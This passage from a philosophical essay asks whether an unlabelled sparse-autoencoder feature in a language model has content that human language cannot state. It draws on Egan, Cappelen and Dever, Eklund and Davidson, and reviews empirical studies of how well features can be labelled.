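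Egan allows for error in two ways. First, a mechanism may miscalculate. To reach for a cup, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, and a drunk person may overshoot because the brain gets the subtraction wrong. Second, a mechanism may calculate correctly in conditions where the result doesn't help. In dim light, the visual system may treat a shadow as an edge even though the filter has computed its usual function. We call this a mistake because we wanted to explain how people see objects. Egan thus takes the standard of error from the ability the theorist wants to explain, rather than from the mechanism's history, as in teleological theories.

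Critics reply that interpretation comes in much earlier than Egan admits. In the comments on Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), one reader argues that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan answers that theorists start by describing an ability in terms of content but need not explain it in those terms. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists can identify a vehicle only by first assuming what it represents. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says that neuroscientists need only find a variable, such as a feature of the stimulus, that correlates with the neural activity. A provisional label can therefore guide the search for a vehicle without becoming part of the finished theory.

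Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points to a more serious problem. If cognitive content helps determine which function a system computes, then the computation is itself partly a gloss. The clock network shows a related difficulty. It receives arbitrary symbols, and we decide which numbers they stand for. Suppose we leave the network unchanged but renumber the symbols by multiplying each number by 5, modulo 12. Then 9 stays 9, 7 becomes 11 and 4 becomes 8, so what we read as 9 + 7 = 4 becomes 9 + 11 = 8, which is also correct modulo 12. The feature that was highest for 0, 5 and 7 is now highest for 0, 1 and 11, and a labeler might call it "close to 0 on the clock".

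Egan can accept part of this. She says that mathematical content also has a practical rationale, and that there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. The description needs to capture the causal organisation of the mechanism, and both numberings do that. But then the line between theory and gloss is less sharp than her examples from vision suggest.

### Whether everything computes something

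A second worry is that mathematical descriptions are too easy to find. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system carries out every computation, because we can pair the successive states of a rock with the steps of any calculation. If they are right, saying that a brain or a network computes something would be trivial. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who have replied, generally by adding conditions on what counts as carrying out a computation.

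Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, does not think that odd pairings can be ruled out completely, but she denies that they make computational explanations trivial. Researchers begin with a system that can do something, such as add or see, and ask how it does so. A rock shows no sign of any such ability. A description of an adder must also hold for sums that nobody has tried. Finally, an adder's user must be able to tell its states apart. Even if changes in a rock's quantum states happened to mirror addition, people could not detect them and so could not use the rock to add.

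Egan also distinguishes computing a function from merely fitting a formula. The planets' motion fits Kepler's laws, but the planets do not compute those laws, because they have no ability that we would explain by supposing that they do mathematics.

This distinction sets a high standard for F, which already fits an exact formula. In a common type of autoencoder, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. The formula gives F's activation at every comma, but every other feature has a formula of the same kind. By contrast, the formulas that Egan finds explanatory usually describe a mechanism as computing a function that mathematicians already understand, and they help to show how computing it contributes to an ability. She accepts that researchers sometimes have to modify a familiar function until they can describe it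 only in terms of the task, as happened with one model of how people parse sentences. F might compute a function like that.

### What the view says of F

At present, F has an exact formula but lacks most of what Egan would count as a theory. Someone would still have to trace how the earlier layers compute F from the words before the comma, and how the later layers use it to predict the next word. On Egan's view, if someone did this, we would know everything about F that the science needs to explain, even if nobody had found a label for it.

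We could still choose a gloss. Someone studying how the model analyses sentences might say that F represents a kind of context, the set C, while someone studying its predictions might say that F represents that the next word belongs to the set W. Each gloss would give F determinate content for its purpose and a standard of error, and Egan would not ask which content was the real one. The activation of 3.1 at "No, the train has already left" might be a mistake by one standard and correct by the other, but without a gloss it is only the value that the formula gives.

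A researcher could also coin a word for F-commas, as the textbook author coined "edgedow", but the word would be useful only if it helped people follow the explanation. The hundreds of failed guesses show that F is hard to gloss in familiar terms. On Egan's view, F has no content independent of anyone's purposes, so the failures are not evidence that the labelers missed any such content.

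## The case that networks have contents outside human language

Unlike Egan, some philosophers think the labelers may have missed a content that F has, because a network could represent things that no human expression states, however long. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community whose average lifespan is falling for no apparent reason. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media posts and other data. The system finds a crucial factor and identifies some of its carriers: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

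The factor might be an undetected disease, and then we would only need to name it. But it might not fit our categories of disease, violence and so on, and then we would not know what sort of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever suppose that no predicate of ours, simple or complex, matches it. (A predicate is an expression, such as "is ill", that is true of some things and not of others.) Because they stipulate this, the example shows at most that alien content is possible. If people avoided the carriers and then lived longer, we would have good reason to think the system had found something real, but we still would not know whether an adequate description of it existed.

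### Grue, maps and probabilities

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three grades of alienness in Cappelen and Dever's examples. The mildest involves odd predicates, like Nelson Goodman's "grue". Given some future time, such as the start of 2050, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before then, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. An emerald that a jeweller examined yesterday is grue, and so is a sapphire that miners first dig up in 2060.

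"Grue" seems to join two unrelated conditions only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". "Bleen" applies to things that are blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not". Norton (2004) stresses this symmetry between the two vocabularies in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*. By the same reasoning, a feature that seems to us to respond to a jumble might respond to something simple in the network's own terms.

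Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, counts one language as alien relative to another if it has different kinds of expressions or different ways of combining them. Propositional logic, for example, can use one letter for "Ann is tall" and another for "Bob is tall", but it has no expression for Ann or for being tall. Predicate logic has both, so it is alien relative to propositional logic. Having words like "grue" would not be enough to make a language alien. Such a word may be too strange for us to learn, but it does the same job in a sentence as "green".

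A language would be alien in Eklund's sense if its contents belonged to unfamiliar logical categories. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own maps. It mixes spatial, temporal and political relations, and its symbols come to depend on one another for their meaning, until no part of a map names or describes a place. The most extreme grade of alien content has no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the language model GPT-3 might have produced English sentences whose contents were constraints on probabilities rather than claims.

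Eklund warns that it is hard to find a convincing example of either. A language in which "Socrates Plato" is a sentence looks alien, but the sentence might just mean that Socrates is Plato. Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure* that shares its title, calls this the disguise objection, that a language we can paraphrase in English was never alien. Eklund sees a dilemma for anyone who offers an example. If they explain the sentence in English, it seems to be English in disguise, and if they don't, listeners may doubt that it means anything. He still believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason why every possible language should be built like ours.

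An unlabelled feature could easily have a content like "grue". F sorts commas, as a predicate would. A feature with a content of an unfamiliar category would have to do some other job. The word "not" changes what the rest of a sentence means without describing anything, and a feature might change what other features represent in a way that no human word does. F might even lack truth conditions, if its content were an adjustment to the probabilities of the next word. But the same effect also fits the claim that the next word belongs to the set W, which is true or false in the ordinary way. What we know about F therefore supports only the mildest grade of content outside human language, an unfamiliar predicate like "grue".

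### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable. He first considers a quick argument, that any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity is equally evidence that the activity is not speech. He accepts the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

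1. To recognise an untranslatable language, we need a test for being a language that does not depend on translation.
2. The most promising test is whether the language fits its speakers' experience.
3. Sentences that fit all possible experience are simply true, so an untranslatable language would be one whose speakers hold largely true sentences that we cannot translate.
4. We understand truth in a foreign language through statements such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white", which end with a translation.
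5. So we have no grasp of truth in a language we cannot translate, and the test fails.

Davidson also considers the idea that a language organises experience or the world. We can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. A language that organised the world would likewise need to pick out separate things, and would then be much like ours.

The weakest step is from 4 to 5. Even if we explain truth through translation for the languages we know, other things could still be accurate. Millikan and Neander have accounts of when a frog's visual state is accurate, and neither account relies on translation.

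Davidson's argument concerns whole languages. He accepts that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, as long as enough of the rest translates. F's situation seems similar, since F belongs to a network that produces English and has many features with good labels. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) offers counterexamples to the further inference that if there are no untranslatable languages, there are no alternative conceptual schemes. The distinction between the two matters here because a model's output could be entirely translatable even if some of its features sorted the world differently from the way we do.

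Davidson's account of interpretation raises a more troublesome point for F. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he thinks an interpreter can work out what people believe only by finding that they mostly agree with her. If a friend with good eyesight calls a ketch a yawl, we would usually conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. Davidson holds that no general principle settles whether the difference is in belief or in concepts. Similarly, if F activates where a proposed label does not apply, we can say either that F has made an error or that the label is wrong.

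Cappelen and Dever reply to Davidson in two ways. They argue first that interpretation can begin well and still produce no translation. We might see that a creature is sorting objects intelligently but find that none of our categories sort them the same way. They also argue, more importantly in their view, that Davidson's method of interpretation requires something with beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither. This claim was easier to defend for GPT-3 than for later models that carry out long tasks, but it remains true of single features.

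However, if Davidson is right that states get their content from interpretation, a feature that we cannot interpret because it has no beliefs has no content at all. The second reply therefore supports alien content only for someone who already accepts another source of content, such as function.

### The talking rock

Cappelen and Dever do not think every regularity amounts to meaning. In one of their examples, Alex insists that a pet rock is saying it is snowing. Beth points out that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that these are human ways of meaning something, and that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

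Alex needs to explain to Beth why the position of crystals should produce meaning. Cappelen and Dever compare this with asking whether creatures without money or jobs could have a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so a decline in barter could count as one, but everyone needing a haircut could not. Similarly, if contents are truth conditions, an account of where they come from must explain why a state is true in some situations and false in others.

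Anyone who says that F has alien content must meet the same requirement. A randomly chosen direction in the network's activation space would have high values on some words and low values on others, but that pattern alone would give it no more meaning than the rock has. The case for F is stronger, because deleting it makes the model's predictions worse. If training preserved F because it improves predictions, a teleological theory could explain why some of its activations are errors.

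But a useful part of a network need not have a content of its own. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a bank whose AI system gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number means about her. The bank answers that no single point in the network means anything, and that only the network as a whole assesses her credit. Lucie doubts this because she cannot see how meaningless steps could produce a judgment about a loan. If the bank's answer also holds for F, then F has no alien content.

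### Building a bridge

Suppose F has a content that we cannot translate. Cappelen and Dever propose two remedies, bridging and integration. Bridging means finding a content of ours that is related to the alien one closely enough to be useful. Our content might be similar to the alien one, much as Frege thought two people could communicate with a name that each understood slightly differently. The two contents might also overlap, as a verbal description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows.

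"Comma" is an overlapping bridge to F. The word may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which part of the text F concerns, but it doesn't explain why F responds after "lunch" and not after "supper".

When contents neither resemble each other nor overlap, we can try to match them by the role they play. On one account, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so it has no truth conditions. A listener can take it to mean "I am in pain", which does have truth conditions. She gets it slightly wrong, but the exchange succeeds well enough. Similarly, if F's content were an adjustment to probabilities, we could report that F makes the words in W more likely. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of exchange "communication*" because the two sides never share a content. They also say that our ideas about the roles of contents, such as explaining action, come from human life and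 may need revising before we can apply them to AI systems.

### Borrowing the feature's content

Integration means making the alien content part of our own language. The obvious way is to coin a word for it and defer to the network for the word's meaning. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to defer, semantic and metasemantic.

Deference is semantic when it is part of what a word means, as with "F-comma", which means "comma to which feature 4127 responds". It is metasemantic when it only explains how the word gets its meaning. Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still mean elms by "elm" because other speakers can tell them apart. "Elm" does not mean "tree that experts call an elm". If we defer to F in the same way, we can use "gloobish", a word Cappelen and Dever invented, for whatever property F represents.

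The two words differ because F can misclassify a comma as gloobish but not as an F-comma. Every comma that activates F is an F-comma by definition, but the comma in "No, the train has already left" might activate F without being gloobish.

Semantic deference is easy because it requires no knowledge of the content, but it also gives us none. Cappelen and Dever define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening Greek words of the *Iliad* mean. Someone who reads no Greek can use "iliadic" correctly, but she could have done as much by quoting the Greek.

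Metasemantic deference would give us the content itself, but it is much harder to achieve. Cappelen and Dever worry that deferring to someone involves respecting what they know, and a network may know nothing. They also doubt that a practice that passes meanings between people must also pass them from a machine to a person. And if F represents nothing definite, "gloobish" cannot get a meaning from it.

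Even if the word gets its meaning, its users may not understand it. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) imagines overhearing an angel use the word "flurg" and introducing our own word for whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that our word might refer to the same thing without representing it in the same way. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate that our word has the same logical form as the angel's, or at least keeps whatever makes that form revealing. This may be hard or impossible in practice, but Richardson sees no reason why it would be impossible in principle, and concludes that no language is alien in Eklund's sense.

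On Richardson's view, we would lack direct understanding, in which hearing a sentence is enough to make us entertain its content. We would understand only indirectly, by knowing that our word means what the angel's word means. Richardson therefore proposes calling a language alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that human languages don't require. "Gloobish" could then be a meaningful English word even though nobody who used it could think of a comma as gloobish in the way we think of a chip as red.

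### An index number and "that shade"

Naming a feature by its index resembles McDowell's "that shade", since both refer to something without describing it. But the viewer who thinks "that shade" can see the shade, while a researcher who says "whatever feature 4127 responds to" may look at a hundred commas that activate the feature and still not see what they have in common.

Kelly's re-identification condition requires being able to recognise the same thing again. The index name fails this condition if the ability has to be the researcher's own. Anyone who keeps a copy of the model and the autoencoder can check a new comma in ten years' time, whereas the viewer may lose track of red27 in a moment, but the researcher does this by reading a number from a screen. A person with a colour meter could find red27 in a paint shop in the same way, and we would not say that she recognised the shade.

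If the researcher may use instruments, the name passes, but only as a name for commas that activate F. The number on the screen shows that F is active, not whether it should be, so the researcher cannot use it to identify which commas are gloobish.

### The case for new words

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim make a more practical case for adding to our vocabulary in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from a diagram of two partly overlapping circles, one for machine concepts and one for human concepts, in which each group has some concepts that the other lacks. They suggest that a concept only machines have may explain the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised human experts. Even in the overlap, they expect many machine and human concepts to differ on close inspection.

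A new word reminds researchers that a network's concept may differ from the similar human one. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give what it responds to a separate name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", so that nobody assumes it is the same as human sentiment. People can also combine a new word with old ones, for example to ask for an answer that is good by the machine's standard but short.

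Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer four opposing views, two of which bear on whether machines have concepts that we cannot state. One is that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow, since models have already progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code. They reply that models still react to tiny changes in their input in ways that people cannot understand, and that machines with superhuman abilities will probably diverge further from us. The first point is evidence of a difference, though not necessarily a difference in concepts. The second is weaker, because a machine can outperform us without using any concept we lack, as a pocket calculator does. Measurements of how far models converge would be better evidence than either.

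The other view is that existing words suffice, because a long enough description can explain any machine concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim partly agree, saying that such a description may always be possible but would be too clumsy to use, as if we had to explain what a house is whenever we wanted to mention one. This is a good reason to coin words, but if a long description can explain a machine's concept, the concept is not outside human language.

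They also accept that people can use a new word to refer to a concept they don't understand. They think a new word succeeds only if learners are able to grasp the concept, which is why one project they describe tried to teach a chess program's concepts to grandmasters rather than beginners.

### An unstatable content for F

If Cappelen and Dever are right, F may have a definite content, and the labelers may have failed because English has no expression for it. But the labelers' failure alone does not show this.

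F's content is harder to show to be alien because F belongs to a finite system. The model can process only texts up to a certain length, so C, the set of contexts in which a comma should activate F, is also finite. Someone who knew which activations were errors could in principle list every context in C. "Comma in one of these contexts", with the list written out, would then be a very long English phrase that was true of exactly the right commas.

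That phrase might still not state F's content. Cappelen and Dever allow that we could know everything an alien predicate applies to without knowing what it means. In a standard example, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of the same animals but differ in meaning. F's content could therefore be alien if it included what unites the contexts in C and no human expression stated what unites them. To show this, researchers would need evidence that F represents what unites those contexts. F's activations and the effects of deleting F may help them decide which contexts belong to C, but so far do not show that F represents anything more.

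## Whether networks have features that match no human concept

The views described so far differ on features that nobody can label. Egan can accept a mathematical description where no everyday word fits. Cappelen and Dever allow for features that no human expression captures. Someone who thinks content needs a concept can say that an unlabelled feature represents nothing definite, which is easier to believe if the feature mixes unrelated things. To judge between these views, we need to know why features in real networks lack labels, and the reason may vary by feature.

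### Five explanations for a missing label

The table applies five possible explanations to F.

| Explanation | What it would mean for F | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature mixes several properties | F responds to commas in lists of clothes, commas after years and a few other kinds | The active examples fall into a few groups, and each group has a label that works on new text |
| The feature is an artefact of the extraction method | The autoencoder divided one ordinary comma feature into two for no good reason | A second feature covers the commas that F leaves out, or F disappears when researchers change the method |
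| Its property is narrow but describable | F follows a rule that nobody has tried yet | A better labeler, or one with more examples, finds a rule that works on new text |
| Its property is describable only in mathematics | F carries a quantity that the network uses in a calculation | A formula predicts F and explains what F contributes, while verbal rules fail |
| Its property has no description we can give | F responds to a single property that neither words nor formulas capture | Longer descriptions and better labelers stop helping, and tests have ruled out the other explanations |

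Deleting F makes the model's predictions worse, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. F could still be an artefact, because deleting half of a useful feature would also make predictions worse. The last explanation is the hardest to support because the evidence for it consists mainly of failed attempts to confirm the others.

### How often descriptions fail

Large-scale measurement began with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Only about 1,000 descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Bills and colleagues suggested that some neurons might mix many concepts and that others might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for".

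Part of the problem was the labeler. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after thinking of counterexamples. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons activated on all and only the texts that fitted their descriptions, and whether they played the causal role that the descriptions implied. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described played little or no such role.

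Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely to separate what single neurons mix together. Descriptions of the resulting features are still far from perfect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested features from the small model Pythia-160M on four collections of text. On average, the descriptions distinguished texts that activated a feature from texts that didn't with a score between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

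These averages were steady, but the scores of individual features varied with the examples sampled. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample from the same texts, the ten best-scoring features were mostly different. On three of their four measures, the overlap was little or no better than chance. On one measure, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. A single low score for F would therefore be weak evidence about F.

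Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used human judgment instead. Three experts sorted all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, with the help of a program that learned from their decisions. For each feature, they could see 20 text examples, along with descriptions by three language models. If the descriptions failed, the expert had to decide whether the language models had missed a pattern or the examples had none.

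| Judgment | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The descriptions fit | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| The labelers missed a pattern | 801 (5%) | 1,430 (9%) | 1,410 (9%) |
| The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |

The agreement between the experts is less impressive than it looks, because they gave final judgments by hand on only 88, 85 and 106 features, and the program extended these to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a more careful sorting of 233 features. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65 out of 1, but the program's scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. Of the features the experts judged by hand, 18 to 24 per cent had no coherent pattern, about half the share in the table. But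 these features weren't a random sample, because the program often selected the ones that were hardest for it to classify.

Kim and colleagues attribute the features without a coherent pattern to the autoencoder. But an expert who saw nothing in common among 20 examples would give the same verdict whether the feature was a mixture, needed a formula or fitted no description. Kim and colleagues accept that mixtures may need their own category. The 43 to 46 per cent is an estimate of the share of features that the experts could not make sense of, whatever the reason.

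### Labelers and autoencoders at fault

Some features look incoherent only at first. One expert in the Gemma study rejected the description "missing" for a feature because few examples seemed to match it. The expert then noticed that other examples expressed absence in different words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the description. Kim and colleagues worry that reading the description first may have biased this expert, who reversed two other judgments in the same way.

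*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives less ambiguous cases. It measures how reliably a feature activates on newly generated texts that resemble its known examples. Some features activated on most of the new texts even though their descriptions scored 0.6 or less. Of eight such features chosen at random, most looked interpretable to a human reader. In these cases the description or the test was probably at fault, and a better labeler could have named the property.

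Eight features showed the opposite mismatch, with descriptions that scored above 0.9 but no activation on any of the new texts. The way the new texts began may explain three of these cases. The other five suggest that a description can fit the examples a labeler sees and still miss what is required to activate the feature.

A puzzling gap in a feature's responses can also come from the autoencoder rather than the network. In the Gemma study, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state". A second feature responded only to "state". Someone who studied only the first feature might spend a long time looking for a property that "station" has and "state" lacks. F's failure to respond after "supper" could have a similar cause. The experts found few such pairs, but they compared only features whose directions were fairly similar.

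Distortion also comes from a few activations that, in some models, are vastly larger than all the others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when the main direction of the activations bypassed the autoencoder, descriptions of the most important features scored better on GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but worse on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. So the method of extraction explains some poor descriptions.

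F may be an artefact, because it responds to commas and artefacts seem to be common among features for punctuation. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder get perfect description scores about 4.5 times as often as features that do not. The features that fail to reappear respond mostly to punctuation and fragments of words.

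### The coffee feature that activates on coffins

A feature can also have a label that seems right but is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features in the model Llama 3.1. One had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff" and so also activated on "coffin". They then gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature, it used other words instead, such as "casket". The feature's causes and effects therefore both concerned the letters rather than the drink.

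A feature for "Morocco" had the same problem, as it also responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature with a label about wine and coffee activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. The cases do suggest that counts of well-labelled features are too high, although Ronge and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not measure how common they are. But the cases don't support the idea that networks have features we cannot describe. "Contains the letters coff" is a complete description that anyone can understand, even though nobody had a use for it before. So a feature can match no concept people ordinarily use and still be easy to describe.

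### Features that are active too often

Ronge and colleagues found a feature that had a label about climate change but was active on almost 97 per cent of tokens. Features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens are called dense, and their examples usually look like a random selection of text. With the figures used earlier, F is active on 2.5 per cent of tokens, so it is not dense.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are an artefact of training the autoencoder. They removed the part of the activations that the dense features described from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part that an equal number of ordinary features described, dense features appeared again. So the autoencoder learned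 dense features in response to something in the model's own activations.

Some of these features are easy to describe by their effect on the next word, even when the texts that activate them seem unrelated. At the layer that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, a fifth of the dense features raised or lowered the probability of next words that began with a particular letter. A labeler who read only the preceding texts would find nothing in common among them. F could be like this too. If the words in W, the set that F makes more likely, shared a first letter, the puzzle about lunch and supper would be much less mysterious.

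Another group of dense features gives good reason to describe features mathematically. The last step of a language model turns its activations into a score for every possible next word, and some directions in the activations have almost no direct effect on these scores. Features that lie largely in such directions made up 40 per cent of the dense features at this layer, and Sun and colleagues found them hard to interpret from the words on which they were active. Yet deleting one pair of them made the model more confident in its predictions.

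A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a direction that the scores ignore can affect confidence. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 that favours one next word over another, and a component of 4 that the scores ignore. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Before the last step, the model rescales the activation to a fixed length, say 1, which leaves 3/5 = 0.6 in the useful direction. Without the ignored component, rescaling would leave 1. If the gap between the two words' scores is twice the useful component, the probability of the favoured word is

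1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 77 per cent with the ignored component

1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 88 per cent without it

The ignored component makes the model less sure without favouring any word. To check that the real features worked through the rescaling, Sun and colleagues deleted the pair again while holding the rescaling factor fixed, and the effect on confidence was much smaller. "Uncertainty" is a fair description of what the pair carries, but the explanation of how it works is mathematical. Other features in the group had little effect on confidence, so this explanation does not cover the whole group.

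The hardest cases are dense features that seem to change their topic from one text to another. They come in pairs with opposite directions. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Amplifying one feature usually pushed the model's continuation towards the topic it had marked in that text. Sun and colleagues had a language model judge which feature each continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts.

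Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair tracks which topic is current, whatever the topics are. It would then work rather like "the former" and "the latter", which have a describable use but no fixed subject. They acknowledge that the pair might instead represent a general property that is hard to interpret. If so, casinos and healthcare would share something that separates them from buyers and press conferences, and nobody has said what it is. This possibility is the closest any of these studies comes to a property without a description, but the topic-tracking explanation is simpler. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features overall.

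### Patterns in images that people cannot see

The idea that networks use properties people miss became prominent through work on image classifiers. Changes to a picture of a panda that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier call it a gibbon. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers make such errors because they pick up real patterns, though many researchers had treated the errors as defects. They altered pictures slightly so that a trained network would misclassify them, then relabelled each picture with the network's mistaken answer, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently wrong labels and tested it on ordinary pictures. In one experiment with ten classes, it got about 63 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

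The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, compares these patterns to a texture typical of sweaters. The texture helps to predict that something is a sweater, but people rely on shape and other cues that are easier to see from a distance.

Cameron Buckner responded in 2020 that we need a theory of artefacts before we can say what these patterns are. An artefact, in his sense, is a product of how a network processes images, as lens flare is a product of a camera. The patterns might be artefacts, or they might be real regularities that people have overlooked and that science could study. Freiesleben notes that such regularities could bear on the question of natural kinds, the categories that exist independently of human purposes. Buckner leaves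 open whether people could come to understand the patterns.

Later work has made the patterns look less significant, though it has not overturned the original experiment. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learned from images without labels. This supports the view that the patterns depend on a particular kind of training. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, so human vision seems to register some of these patterns, even if nobody can identify them.

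Model metamers are evidence of a different mismatch between networks and people. A metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural picture or sound, although the two may be physically very different. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers by starting from noise and adjusting it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for the original. The network classified both the same way, but people often could not recognise metamers matched at a late layer.

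Such a network groups together things that look or sound completely different to us. But other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that much of the grouping was peculiar to one network rather than based on a real property that people miss. Training a network to resist tiny changes to its input also made its metamers easier for people to recognise, so the mismatch partly results from how engineers train networks. Both lines of research concern whole image or sound classifiers. They make it more plausible that a network could have features outside our concepts, but they do not identify such features in a language model.

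### Evidence that networks share our concepts

Comparisons with human similarity ratings, by contrast, suggest that networks represent many concepts much as people do. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) studied three Pythia models and identified the neurons that best distinguished texts about a given thing, such as a cat, from other texts. They measured the similarity of two concepts by how many of these neurons the concepts shared, then compared the results with human ratings of 1,000 pairs of words. The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest, compared with 0.84 between people.

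The neurons also reflected the broader categories people use. Of the neurons shared by the concepts dog, cat, horse and cheetah, 42 per cent were also neurons for animals in general, compared with less than 10 per cent in control comparisons.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the model LLaMA3-70B definitions and had it supply the words. After seeing 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89 per cent of the time. The activations it formed while doing this predicted human similarity ratings with a correlation of about 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. They also predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

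These results make it very unlikely that language models have a wholly foreign set of concepts. But both studies started with human words and looked for what corresponded to them in the network, so neither could have found a feature like F. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, make a similar criticism of methods that test a network against a fixed list of concepts, which can miss new representations the network has learned.

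A more general argument is that if all capable models are converging on one representation of the world, and human concepts reflect the same world, features that match no human concept should become rarer. Xu and colleagues compared 67 language models and found that the better ones organised concepts more similarly. Models that organised concepts more like LLaMA3-70B were also better at finding words from definitions, with a correlation of 0.87.

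The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this claim to models of different kinds. Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, tested whether captions that were neighbours in a language model belonged to pictures that were neighbours in a vision model. Agreement rose as the language models improved, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches, the agreement about close neighbours remained, but most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared.

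That result supports a modest version of convergence, in which capable models tend to put the same things near each other. One model could still have many features that another lacks. Even if models did converge, their features might not all match human concepts, because the models might come to share a useful distinction that no person has ever drawn.

### Networks with both kinds of concept

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Engineers can adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, so he argues that it must have learned patterns useful beyond the first task. By adding and subtracting directions for human concepts, researchers have shown that some classifiers use them. One classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines. But imperceptible changes to their inputs can fool classifiers, which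 he argues would not happen if they used all and only human concepts. He speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

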